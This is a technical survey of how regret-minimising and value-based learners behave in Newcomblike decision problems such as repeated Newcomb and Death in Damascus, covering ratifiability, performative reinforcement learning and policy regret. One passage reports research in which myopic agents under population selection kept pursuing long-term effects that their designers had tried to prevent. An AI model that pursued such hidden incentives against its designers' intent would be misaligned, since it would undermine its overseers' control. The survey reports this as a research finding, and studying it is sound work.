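The predictor need not be perfect. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, it reads the policy with an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1 and predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). With the payoffs of the running example, the average reward is then

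$$15-10\alpha+(20\alpha-15)\,p,$$

so always one-boxing is the best policy if α is above 0.75 and always two-boxing is the best if α is below it. But two-boxing is 5 ahead in every round at any accuracy, so Hedge's policy changes exactly as in the table. If the predictor guesses at random, this raises Hedge's average reward from 7.5 to 10, the most any policy can earn. If the predictor is perfect, it lowers the reward from 7.5 to 5, the least any policy can earn. The agent in the paper, by contrast, knows the payoffs and the accuracy and compares whole policies, with nothing to learn. It changes from two-boxing to one-boxing at the right accuracy, which is 0.55 in the paper's version because the transparent box holds only 1.

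### A predictor that foresees the action

If the predictor foresees the action, the opaque box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. The agent receives 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, and the payoffs of 15 and 0 never occur. A learner that learns from its own rewards will therefore come to one-box if it tries both actions often enough. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary one in which each action has its own average reward.

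Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that an agent behaves as EDT recommends if it chooses actions that have been followed by high rewards in similar past problems. The proof is trivial, by Oesterheld's account, because the average reward that has followed an action estimates the expected reward conditional on that action.

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with a simulated underwater robot that decides whether to repair an oil leak. Its costs depend on a prediction that is right with a fixed probability. The payoffs are the same as in the running example apart from the units, and repairing corresponds to one-boxing. The robot learned over 10,000 rounds, either with SARSA, a standard algorithm that estimates each action's value,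 or by averaging each action's payoffs. SARSA learned to repair when the prediction was very accurate and not to repair when it was very inaccurate. Near 75 per cent accuracy, where both actions are worth the same, it chose more or less at random. The averaging learner came even closer to always choosing the action with the higher expected utility.

A learner that sees both options' payoffs after each round learns to two-box instead. When it one-boxes and gets 10, it sees that two-boxing would have paid 15, and when it two-boxes and gets 5, it sees that one-boxing would have paid 0. Two-boxing is always ahead by 5, so Hedge again follows the table and earns about 5 per round. The extra feedback halves the learner's reward because it includes payoffs the learner can never get. For example, a one-boxer that sees the 15 and switches to two-boxing gets 5.

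The regret theorems don't cover this predictor, because it sees the draw. Pokutta and Xu (2021), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, call such an adversary anticipatory. They argue that researchers have confused it with one that knows only past draws, and so have reached invalid conclusions. The usual proof for randomised Hedge treats the learner's expected reward as the probability-weighted average of the actions' rewards, a step that fails if the rewards change with the draw.

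The step that fails for Exp3 is easy to see in the derivation given in University of Washington lecture notes. Exp3's estimated reward for action a averages

$$p(a)\cdot\frac{r(a)}{p(a)}+(1-p(a))\cdot 0=r(a).$$

This requires r(a) to be the same whether or not the learner draws a. When the predictor foresees the draw, the estimates average 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. External regret instead holds the contents of the boxes fixed, which gives averages of 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing. Two-boxing is therefore 5 worse than one-boxing in the estimates but 5 better in the regret formula. If Exp3 mixes in a little uniform random choice, it ends up one-boxing in nearly every round. It then earns nearly 10 per round, but its regret is close to 5 per round, so the guarantee fails.

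The theorem no longer guarantees low regret in this problem, but full-feedback Hedge still achieves it because two-boxing beats one-boxing by the same amount in every round.

Pokutta and Xu point out that a version of Hedge that outputs the weighted average of the options keeps its guarantee even against anticipatory adversaries, because it makes no random draw. This works for an investor, who can put 70 per cent of their money in one share, but nobody can take 70 per cent of an action in Newcomb's problem. Choosing a single action without randomising doesn't help either. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that for every deterministic algorithm, some sequence of outcomes makes it lose in every round, although the best of K actions loses in at most one round in K.

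### A predictor that extrapolates from past play

The simplest extrapolating predictor remembers one round and expects the agent to repeat its last action. The opaque box is then full if and only if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing costs the agent 5 now and adds 10 to its reward in the next round, whatever it does then. If the agent values a reward in the next round at g times a reward now, where g is its discount factor, one-boxing pays when

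$$10g>5,\quad\text{that is, when } g>\tfrac12.$$

When the predictor has a longer memory, the agent must be more patient to benefit from one-boxing. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of the last ten rounds in which the agent one-boxed. One-boxing then adds 1 to the expected reward in each of the next ten rounds, and it is worthwhile only if g is above about 0.87.

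A learner that considers only the current round two-boxes, no matter how patient its designer is. The regret theorems hold in full here because the predictor doesn't know the current draw. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that Hedge's guarantee covers adaptive adversaries, which may use the results of earlier draws. Hedge therefore achieves low regret by learning to two-box, and it earns about 5 per round.

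Some learners that ignore the future behave differently. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous action. With the discount factor set to 0, they expected the agents to defect. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next reward, so this is the running example in different units. REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when its reward was high, almost always defected. But Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

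Krueger and colleagues explain this by the correlation between successive actions. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly sees the reward for cooperating after it has just cooperated, and the reward for defecting after it has just defected. In the units of the running example, if each action follows itself 90 per cent of the time, one-boxing averages 0.9 × 10 = 9 and two-boxing averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. To a learner that sees only its own rewards, the predictor looks much like one that foresees the action with 90 per cent accuracy. Five runs are few, and the effect did not appear in the other two, so this shows only that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee two-boxing.

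Agents also cooperated more when Krueger and colleagues trained several side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Selection favoured agents whose habit of cooperating had already improved their own situation. The researchers considered this a failure because they wanted a way to build systems that don't pursue long-term effects. Cooperation fell to near the usual level when they moved each agent to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. With small populations and very frequent selection, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

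### Can minimising regret be irrational?

Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem to argue against making low regret a requirement of rationality. One-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2, where p is again the probability of one-boxing, and two-boxing is worth p/4 more. The average reward and regret are

$$\text{reward}=\frac14+\frac p2+(1-p)\frac p4,\qquad \text{regret}=p\cdot\frac p4=\frac{p^2}{4}.$$

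Both increase with p. An agent that always one-boxes earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always two-boxes earns 1/4 and has no regret, so the policy with the least regret also earns the least reward. The same policy comes out best under the competitive ratio, which divides the best action's reward by the agent's own instead of subtracting. The ratio is 4/3 for an agent that always one-boxes and 1, its lowest possible value, for one that always two-boxes.

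Hedge moves towards the worst policy more slowly here, because the advantage of two-boxing shrinks along with p. With a learning rate of 0.1, p falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 1,000.

This will not persuade someone who thinks two-boxing is rational. The next variant from Oesterheld and colleagues avoids that dispute by making both actions worth 1/4 + p/2. Every policy then has zero regret, although always taking the first action earns 3/4 and never taking it earns 1/4. Hedge stays at p = 0.5 because the two rewards are equal in every round. Low regret does not require a bad policy here, but it does not favour the best one either. Emptying the transparent box in the running example would have the same effect.

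In some problems, an agent earns a high reward by taking a certain action with only a small probability. An agent that does so has high regret for not taking the action more often. A regret minimiser will therefore take it with high probability in a substantial share of the rounds and lose the high reward.

Defenders of regret can reply that it was never meant for environments that respond to the learner. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that external regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues had already given a similar example in 2012. Suppose that whenever a learner takes a certain action, the adversary gives every action the maximum loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that always takes this action incurs the maximum loss from the second round on but has almost no regret, because any other action would have had the same loss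 in those rounds.

This reply defends the theorems, which guarantee low regret where their assumptions hold, but it doesn't defend low regret as a general standard of rational choice, which is what Oesterheld and colleagues reject. A learner also may not know whether its environment responds to it. Hedge receives the same reward differences from a predictor that guesses at random as from one that reads its policy perfectly, so it can't use those differences to distinguish the two.

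Researchers who accept the reply have changed the comparator. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses policy regret and lets the adversary respond to the learner's last m policies, including the current one. With m = 1, this adversary is a predictor that reads the current policy. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) applies a similar measure to predictive models that change the behaviour they predict. It compares each model with the one that does best once people have responded to it. By this measure, the regret in the running example is the shortfall, 5 − 5p, and minimising it leads to one-boxing.

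### Why *Death in Damascus* turns out differently

In *Death in Damascus*, minimising external regret is good for the agent. If the man stays in Damascus with probability d and Death reads his policy, staying pays 10(1 − d) on average and fleeing pays 10d. Let x be the distance between d and 1/2. Then

$$\text{external regret}=10x+20x^2,\qquad \text{shortfall from the best policy}=20x^2.$$

Both are zero at a fair coin and grow with distance from it, so lowering one also lowers the other. Starting from d = 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.1, Hedge's next five policies stay with probability 0.80, 0.69, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.53. The average reward rises from 1.8 to 4.99, almost the maximum of 5.

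The contrast with Newcomb's problem comes from the two ways in which a change of policy affects the average reward. Let p be the probability of the first action, and let $r_1(p)$ and $r_2(p)$ be the average rewards of the two actions when the predictor has read p. Then

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2\big]=\underbrace{(r_1-r_2)}_{\text{taking a different action}}+\underbrace{p\,r_1'+(1-p)\,r_2'}_{\text{changing the prediction}}.$$

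Hedge responds only to the first part. In Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is the first action, the first part is −5 and the second is +10, so Hedge lowers p even though raising it would increase the reward. In *Death in Damascus*, where staying is the first action, each part equals 10 − 20d, so the half of the effect that Hedge responds to always has the same sign as the whole effect.

The learning rate, η, still matters. Near the fair coin, each update multiplies the man's distance from it by about 1 − 5η. If η is above 0.4, each update takes him past the fair coin and leaves him farther from it than before, so he never settles. With η = 1, he ends up alternating between a more than 99 per cent chance of staying and a more than 99 per cent chance of fleeing, unless he starts at exactly a fair coin. Death reads each policy as it changes, and the man earns only about 0.14 per round.

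## Learners that estimate the value of actions

Hedge uses the reward that every action would have given. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, an agent usually sees only the reward of the action it took. Many such agents estimate the value of each action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues studied which policies these value-based learners settle on when rewards depend on the policy. They proved that any policy the learner settles on uses only actions that are best for an agent following that policy. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the only such policy is to always two-box. But the learner may never settle on a policy, and one that keeps changing its policy can get much more or much less reward than one that settles.

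### Newcomblike decision processes

Reinforcement learning normally models the environment as a Markov decision process. The agent is in one of several states, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The chances of each outcome depend only on the current state and the action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they also depend on the policy. Formally, the process is a tuple

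$$\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma\rangle,$$

where S contains the states and A the actions, both finite in number, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. An agent that takes action a in state s while following policy π moves to a random state s′, drawn from T(s, a, π), and receives a random, bounded reward R(s, a, s′, π). These functions also cover actions that π never takes, so the model specifies what two-boxing would pay an agent that always one-boxes. The repeated Newcomb problem needs only one state, with γ set to 0, and so do the other examples below unless the text says otherwise.

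Most of the theorems require a continuous process, in which a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. Bell and colleagues consider this realistic because, if a predictor estimates the agent's probabilities from samples, its responses vary smoothly with the policy.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises the model to environments that run a copy of the agent to determine what it would do after any history. One such environment computes how the agent would act if every reward so far had been zero. A Newcomblike decision process can use the agent's hypothetical behaviour only after histories that differ from the real one in the latest observation.

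### From estimates to a policy

Let $q_\pi(a\mid s)$ be the true value of action a in state s for an agent that follows π: the expected discounted reward from taking a now and choosing by π afterwards. The learner does not know this number and keeps an estimate Q. In Q-learning, after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and receiving $r_t$, it updates the estimate to

$$Q_{t+1}(a_t\mid s_t)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(a_t\mid s_t)+\alpha\big(r_t+\gamma\max_a Q_t(a\mid s_{t+1})\big).$$

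With one state and γ = 0, the update just moves the estimate towards the latest reward. If the learning rate α is 1/n the nth time the learner takes an action, the estimate is the average of all the rewards that action has produced.

An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others. A softmax learner takes each action with probability

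$$\pi_t(a)=\frac{e^{Q_t(a)/\beta_t}}{\sum_b e^{Q_t(b)/\beta_t}},$$

where the temperature β sets how much it explores. With estimates of 0 and 5, softmax takes the worse action 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 5 and 0.7 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Hedge applies the same formula to total rewards, so after t rounds with learning rate η it matches a softmax learner that sees every action's average reward and has a temperature of 1/(ηt). Bell and colleagues let ε or β fall to zero over time.

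### Strong and weak ratifiability

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest value, given the policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\; a\in\arg\max_b q_\pi(b\mid s).$$

In a one-state problem, a policy is strongly ratifiable exactly when its expected external regret is zero, because the agent's average reward falls short of the best action's value if and only if it sometimes takes a worse action. So if a no-regret learner's policy settles, it settles on a strongly ratifiable one.

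A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it might take have equal value, whatever the other actions are worth. Every policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always one-boxing.

In the coordination game, the agent plays against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. In the table, x is the probability of the first action.

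| Problem (first action) | Value of first action | Value of second action | Strongly ratifiable policies | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb (one-boxing) | 10x | 10x + 5 | x = 0, earning 5 | x = 1, earning 10 |
| *Death in Damascus* (staying) | 10(1 − x) | 10x | x = 1/2, earning 5 | the same |
| Coordination game (a) | 2x | 1 − x | x = 1, earning 2; x = 0, earning 1; x = 1/3, earning 2/3 | x = 1, earning 2 |

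The optimal policy may not even be weakly ratifiable. In another example from Bell and colleagues, the first action is worth $1-100(x-\tfrac12)^2$, where $x$ is the probability of taking it, and the second is worth 1 less. The best policy takes the first action with probability 101/200 and earns about 0.50. Because the first action is always better by 1, the only strongly ratifiable policy always takes it and earns −24.

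### Why a policy that settles must be ratifiable

The central theorem assumes that the learner is greedy in the limit, which means that it almost always takes an action with nearly the highest estimate. It also assumes that the estimates are accurate in the limit, which means that they approach the true values if the policy converges. Suppose the policy converges to some π that takes an action with positive probability although another action is better by δ. The estimates approach the values under π, so from some round onwards the worse action's estimate is at least δ/2 below the highest. Since the learner is greedy in the limit, its probability of taking the worse action goes to zero, which contradicts the assumption that π takes that action with positive probability.

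The action-value estimates of Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA become accurate in the limit if the problem is continuous and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rate must also shrink slowly enough to outweigh early errors and fast enough to average out noise, as 1/n does.

A learner that stops exploring may never correct its estimates for the actions it no longer takes. Bell and colleagues prove that its policy, if it settles, must still be weakly ratifiable. Weak ratifiability allows a learner to one-box forever in Newcomb's problem. If the learner stops trying two-boxing while one-boxing looks better, it keeps receiving 10 and never finds out that two-boxing would have paid 15.

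### Why a ratifiable policy exists

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a strongly ratifiable policy. To prove this, Bell and colleagues take a policy π and hold the environment's response to it fixed, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. Let φ(π) be the set of optimal policies for that process. The policy π is strongly ratifiable if it belongs to φ(π).

The set φ(π) is never empty, and it contains every mixture of its members. By continuity, if a sequence of policies approaches π and optimal replies to those policies approach a policy λ, then λ is an optimal reply to π. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, any map with these properties on the set of policies sends some policy to a set that contains it.

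In *Death in Damascus*, φ contains only fleeing if the man stays with probability above 1/2, only staying if that probability is below 1/2, and every policy if it is exactly 1/2. Flipping a fair coin is therefore the only policy in its own set. If Death instead goes to Damascus whenever the man stays with probability at least 1/2, and to Aleppo otherwise, Death's response is discontinuous at 1/2. No ratifiable policy then exists, because whatever the man's policy is, one city is certainly safe and he sometimes goes to the other.

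### Policies that never settle

Even when a ratifiable policy exists, the learner may be unable to reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, the ratifiable policy is to choose between the two cities with a fair coin. An ε-greedy learner always favours one city and goes there almost every time as ε shrinks, so it cannot converge to this policy. If it explores infinitely often, it cannot converge to any other policy either.

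Softmax can represent a fair coin, because equal estimates give equal probabilities. To show that it can also fail, Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions arranged in a circle. Write $x_i$ for the probability of action i. As long as every probability is at least 1/4, action i is worth, on average,

$$x_{i+1}+4\cdot 13^3\, x_i\,(x_1-\tfrac14)(x_2-\tfrac14)(x_3-\tfrac14),$$

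where action 1 follows action 3. If any probability is below 1/4, only the first term remains. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take each action with probability 1/3.

Near this policy, the second term gives a higher reward to whichever action the agent takes more often. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, for example, the actions are worth about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The learner's estimates then rise most for the action it already favours, so it favours that action more. As the temperature falls, ever smaller differences between estimates produce the same difference in probabilities, and averaging over past rewards cannot keep the learner near this policy.

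Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner's policy almost surely does not converge in this problem if the learner's temperature goes to zero, it explores infinitely often and it uses the same learning rate for every action. The rewards must also include some noise, so that estimates are never exactly tied. The learner is therefore pushed away from the uniform policy, which is ratifiable and optimal, with an average reward of about 2.03. A policy that takes any action with probability below 1/4 earns at most 1/3.

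### How often the learner takes each action

A learner that keeps changing its policy may still take each action in a stable share of rounds. Bell and colleagues study one-state problems and learners, such as ε-greedy ones, whose probability of taking an action with the highest estimated value approaches 1. They prove that if the shares converge, they must meet three conditions. Let $q_a(b)$ be the value of action b to an agent that always takes a.

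- All actions with a positive share have the same value $q_a(a)$ when the agent always takes them. Call this value U. The learner takes a almost only when its policy is close to always taking a, so its estimate of a approaches $q_a(a)$, and it would abandon any action with a lower estimate.
- If several actions have a positive share, then for each such action a, some other action b has $q_a(b)\ge q_a(a)$. Otherwise the learner would eventually favour a and never leave it.
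- If the learner tries an action b infinitely often but its share is zero, then either $q_a(b)\le U$ for some action a with a positive share, or $q_b(b)<U$. This assumes that nearly all the trials of b happen while the policy is close to always taking one of the actions with a positive share.

In *Death in Damascus*, always staying and always fleeing both earn 0, and each makes the other city the better choice, so the man can end up dividing his time between them. If he is an ε-greedy learner who averages each city's past rewards, he favours each city half the time in the long run. From a record of his actions alone, he would look like someone tossing a fair coin. But Death reads his current policy, and with ε at 0.01 the man earns only about 0.2 per round, compared with 5 for tossing the coin. His external regret is about 4.8 per round, because always going to the same city would have earned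 5 against the same predictions.

In Newcomb's problem, the first condition rules out any lasting split between one-boxing and two-boxing, since always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. The conditions still allow the share of one-boxing to approach 1, even though a learner that explores infinitely often cannot settle on one-boxing.

An ε-greedy learner that averages past rewards can behave in this way. Suppose it favours one-boxing, with an estimate near 10, and its estimate for two-boxing is just below that. When it experiments with two-boxing, it receives 15, which raises its estimate for two-boxing above its estimate for one-boxing. The learner now favours two-boxing, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the learner receives 5. Its estimate for two-boxing falls again, and it returns to one-boxing until the next experiment. Since a 15 and a 5 average to 10,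 the learner two-boxes about twice for every experiment, and two-boxing becomes rare as ε shrinks.

If ε stays at 0.1, the estimated values of the two actions are equal when the learner favours one-boxing in about 83 per cent of rounds, and it earns about 8.8 per round. A learner that starts with a clear preference for two-boxing can keep that preference and earn 5.5 per round. The theorem about ratifiable policies is correct in both cases, but it does not imply that every value-based learner ends up two-boxing.

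### The simulations

Bell and colleagues tested softmax in *Asymmetric Death in Damascus*, where dying in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability y, the expected reward is 10y for Damascus and 10 − 5y for Aleppo. These are equal at y = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the optimal one, with an expected reward of about 6.67. They chose this version so that the uniform policy softmax produces at high temperatures could not be mistaken for convergence.

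The temperature in round n was $n^{-\alpha}$, where α here sets the speed of cooling. Bell and colleagues counted a run as successful if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. This threshold distinguishes the ratifiable policy from always going to Aleppo, which yields only 5. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The learner reliably reached the ratifiable policy if it cooled slowly enough, as in one run they plotted at α = 0.3.

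Bell and colleagues repeatedly found a kink in the success rate at α = 0.5 and do not consider it an artefact. A likely explanation is that random error in an average of n rewards shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. If the temperature falls faster than that, the error grows relative to the temperature and can push the policy to one extreme before the learner has reliable estimates. The evidence that softmax succeeds with slow cooling comes from these simulations, not from a proof.

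In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent again draws from the agent's own policy. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax with slow cooling does not converge in this game, and they support this with five runs at a temperature of 1/log t. They also believe that an ε-greedy learner's action shares do not converge. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the learner switched between favourite actions in increasingly long oscillations. When it favoured rock, so did the opponent, and the learner's experiments with paper began to win. But its estimate for paper also included old losses to scissors, and it needed more new wins to outweigh them as the history grew.

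A learner does better in this game if it fails to settle on a policy. The only ratifiable policy plays each action with equal probability and earns −3 on average, the lowest reward of any policy. Always playing the same action gives a draw every round and earns 0, the highest reward. With ε at 0.01, the ε-greedy learner nearly always draws and earns about −0.09 per round, whichever action it currently favours.

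### Fictitious play and Nash equilibrium

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player assumes the opponent will keep choosing each action as often as in the past, and plays a best reply. Bell and colleagues point out that fictitious play and value-based learning have similar limits. Fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium. It always does so in two-player zero-sum games and in nearly all games with two actions per player, but in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which it never converges.

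The correspondence is exact if the agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy. A policy is then strongly ratifiable if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, this game is the repeated Newcomb problem, and always two-boxing corresponds to mutual defection. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best reply, a ratifiable policy must also have the highest guaranteed payoff, as the fair coin does against Death.

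A Newcomblike decision process is more general than a game because the environment can respond to the policy in any way, not only with best replies. Bell and colleagues think this matters for self-driving cars, since human drivers have a simplified idea of how a car behaves and reason poorly about rare crashes.

### Policy gradients and retraining

Bell and colleagues left open whether their results extend to other kinds of learner, including policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy in the direction that seems to raise its expected reward. A separate literature has since addressed much of this question. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that it brings about, and performatively optimal if it earns the most once the environment has responded. In the terms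 used here, these are strongly ratifiable and optimal policies, respectively. Strong ratifiability is a notion of equilibrium for Bell and colleagues' model because it uses expected rewards, although Mandal and colleagues think that the model's random responses prevent it from having one.

Mandal and colleagues study repeated retraining, in which the learner finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, observes how the environment changes and starts again. In Newcomb's problem, retraining leads to two-boxing after one step. In *Death in Damascus*, the man switches between the cities forever. Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few actions and the environment does not respond too strongly. In *Death in Damascus*, with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities,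 each retraining step multiplies the difference between the man's probability of choosing a given city and one half by −10/λ, so he converges to choosing each city with equal probability if λ is above 10.

They also prove convergence to a stable policy for a version that takes small gradient steps. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) extends such results to a class of games in which several learners reach approximately stable equilibria by policy gradient. Ordinary gradient learners thus tend to converge to the same kind of policy as value-based learners, because both respond to the effect of taking a different action but not to the effect of changing the prediction.

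*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing effect through two extra terms in the gradient, one for how rewards change with the policy and one for how transitions do. In the running example, the extra terms outweigh the ordinary part of the gradient, so the learner moves towards one-boxing. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm earned more than retraining methods that aim for stability. The convergence theorem is less impressive because it allows a final shortfall of order 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the largest total reward the agent could earn.

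Calculating the extra terms in the gradient requires a model of how the environment responds to the policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate the whole gradient by comparing the total rewards of slightly different policies. Their method reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time if a penalty for predictable behaviour outweighs the environment's response. The policy is optimal for the reward with this penalty included.

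There is less evidence about model-based learners, which learn how the environment works and plan accordingly. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also finds the best policies in *Death in Damascus*, its asymmetric version and the coordination game, but its designers give it the rules in advance.

### Stability without continuity

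Learners that randomise over several policies can avoid some of these convergence problems. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) studies predictive models that influence the outcomes they predict. In one example, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. No single prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard.

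Farina and Perdomo prove that one can instead run any no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then deploy one of the T resulting models at random. On the outcomes that these models bring about, no fixed alternative would do better on average by more than the algorithm's average regret. This result does not require continuity. But the comparison does not account for how the alternative would itself change the outcomes, so in Newcomb's problem a stable mixture still consists almost entirely of two-boxing.

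With several states, this result holds only in a weaker form. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no complete alternative policy would do better in the environments the mixture brings about. It is locally stable if it passes a test that weights each state by how often the current policies visit it, so a plan that pays off only through rarely visited states has little effect on the test. For a single policy, local stability is the same as strong ratifiability in the states the policy visits.

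Running a version of Hedge in each state makes the mixture of its policies locally stable, however abruptly the environment responds, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Mandal constructs a chain of states in which some mixture is perfectly stable locally, but every mixture leaves a global gap that never closes. If the policy has only a limited effect on the transitions, Hedge comes close to global stability, but a learner that sees only the states it visits cannot in general remove the remaining gap.

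## Policy regret: counting how the other side would have responded

Hedge learns to two-box because external regret compares it with an agent that acts differently but finds the same boxes. Policy regret lets the environment respond to the alternative behaviour from the first round on. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$ after the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. Then

$$\text{external regret}=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)-\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t),$$

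$$\text{policy regret}=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a,\dots,a)-\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

Both comparators take one fixed action, and the two measures agree if the environment is oblivious.

*On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory* (Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues, 2002) was the first paper to study policy regret. It was motivated by actions with long-term effects and by penalties for switching between actions. Ten years later, Arora and colleagues named the quantity and extended the analysis to bandit feedback.

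Against the predictor that predicts the agent will repeat its last action, policy regret is how much less the agent earns than it would have by always one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes in a share s of the rounds, then in the long run its external regret is 5s per round and its policy regret is 5 − 5s per round.

### A first move that cannot be undone

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. Every action gives a reward of 1 in round 1. From round 2 on, every action gives 0 if the learner's first action was y, and 1 otherwise. A learner that starts with y with probability p therefore has an expected policy regret of p(T − 1), because any other fixed action would have earned 1 in every round.

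For any learner, there is an environment of this kind in which y is the action the learner is most likely to take first. With two actions, p is then at least 1/2, so the expected policy regret after 10,000 rounds is at least about 5,000. Learning cannot help, because the learner makes the harmful choice before it has seen any reward. External regret is zero throughout because all actions give the same reward in each round. A lender that never again deals with a customer who has defaulted once is a similar environment.

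An adversary with a long memory can also hurt a learner gradually. In another of their examples, the adversary runs its own copy of Exp3 on the learner's record and sets each action's loss to the probability that the copy would give it. If the learner also uses Exp3, its policy approaches uniform, so with two actions it loses about 1/2 per round. A player who always took the same action would lose almost nothing per round in the long run, because the copy would learn to avoid it and that action's loss would shrink.

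### Blocks of repeated play

Low policy regret becomes possible if the environment has bounded memory, meaning that the reward depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. A penalty for switching actions and the predictor that predicts a repetition both require only m = 1.

Arora and colleagues turn any bandit algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret by making it decide less often. They divide the rounds into blocks of length τ. The algorithm picks an action at the start of a block, the learner repeats that action until the block ends, and the algorithm receives the block's average reward as if the block were a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, rewards depend only on the current action, so the learner gets the same reward as if it had always taken that action.

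If the original algorithm has an external regret of R(J) after J rounds and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac T\tau\right)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The first term is the algorithm's own regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by τ because each block lasts τ rounds. The second allows for m rounds at the start of each block in which the environment may still be responding to the previous block, and the third covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. For Exp3, whose regret over J blocks grows like $\sqrt J$, the best block length grows like $T^{1/3}$, which makes the policy regret grow like $T^{2/3}$.

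In the running example, blocks change what the learner learns. Against the predictor that expects a repetition, one-boxing for a whole block averages

$$5-\frac{10}{\tau}$$

more per round than two-boxing for the whole block, whatever the agent did before. With blocks of one round, two-boxing is ahead by 5. With blocks of two rounds the actions tie, and with blocks of ten one-boxing is ahead by 4. The same algorithm that learns to two-box when it decides every round will therefore learn to one-box when it decides every ten rounds. If the predictor instead fills the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing in the last ten rounds, the blocks must last at least 12 rounds before one-boxing looks better.

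The learner doesn't need to know m, although the bound grows in proportion to m + 1. In general, an external regret of order $T^q$ becomes a policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$. Arora and colleagues apply this to several bandit problems:

| What the learner chooses | External regret of the original algorithm | Policy regret with blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One of finitely many actions | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
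| A point in a convex set, with linear losses | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| A point in a convex set, with convex losses | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{4/5}$ |

A learner that knows m can ignore the first m rewards of each block. The original algorithm then needs a guarantee only against oblivious environments, so the learner can use a better algorithm in its place, which improves the rate for linear losses to $T^{2/3}$.

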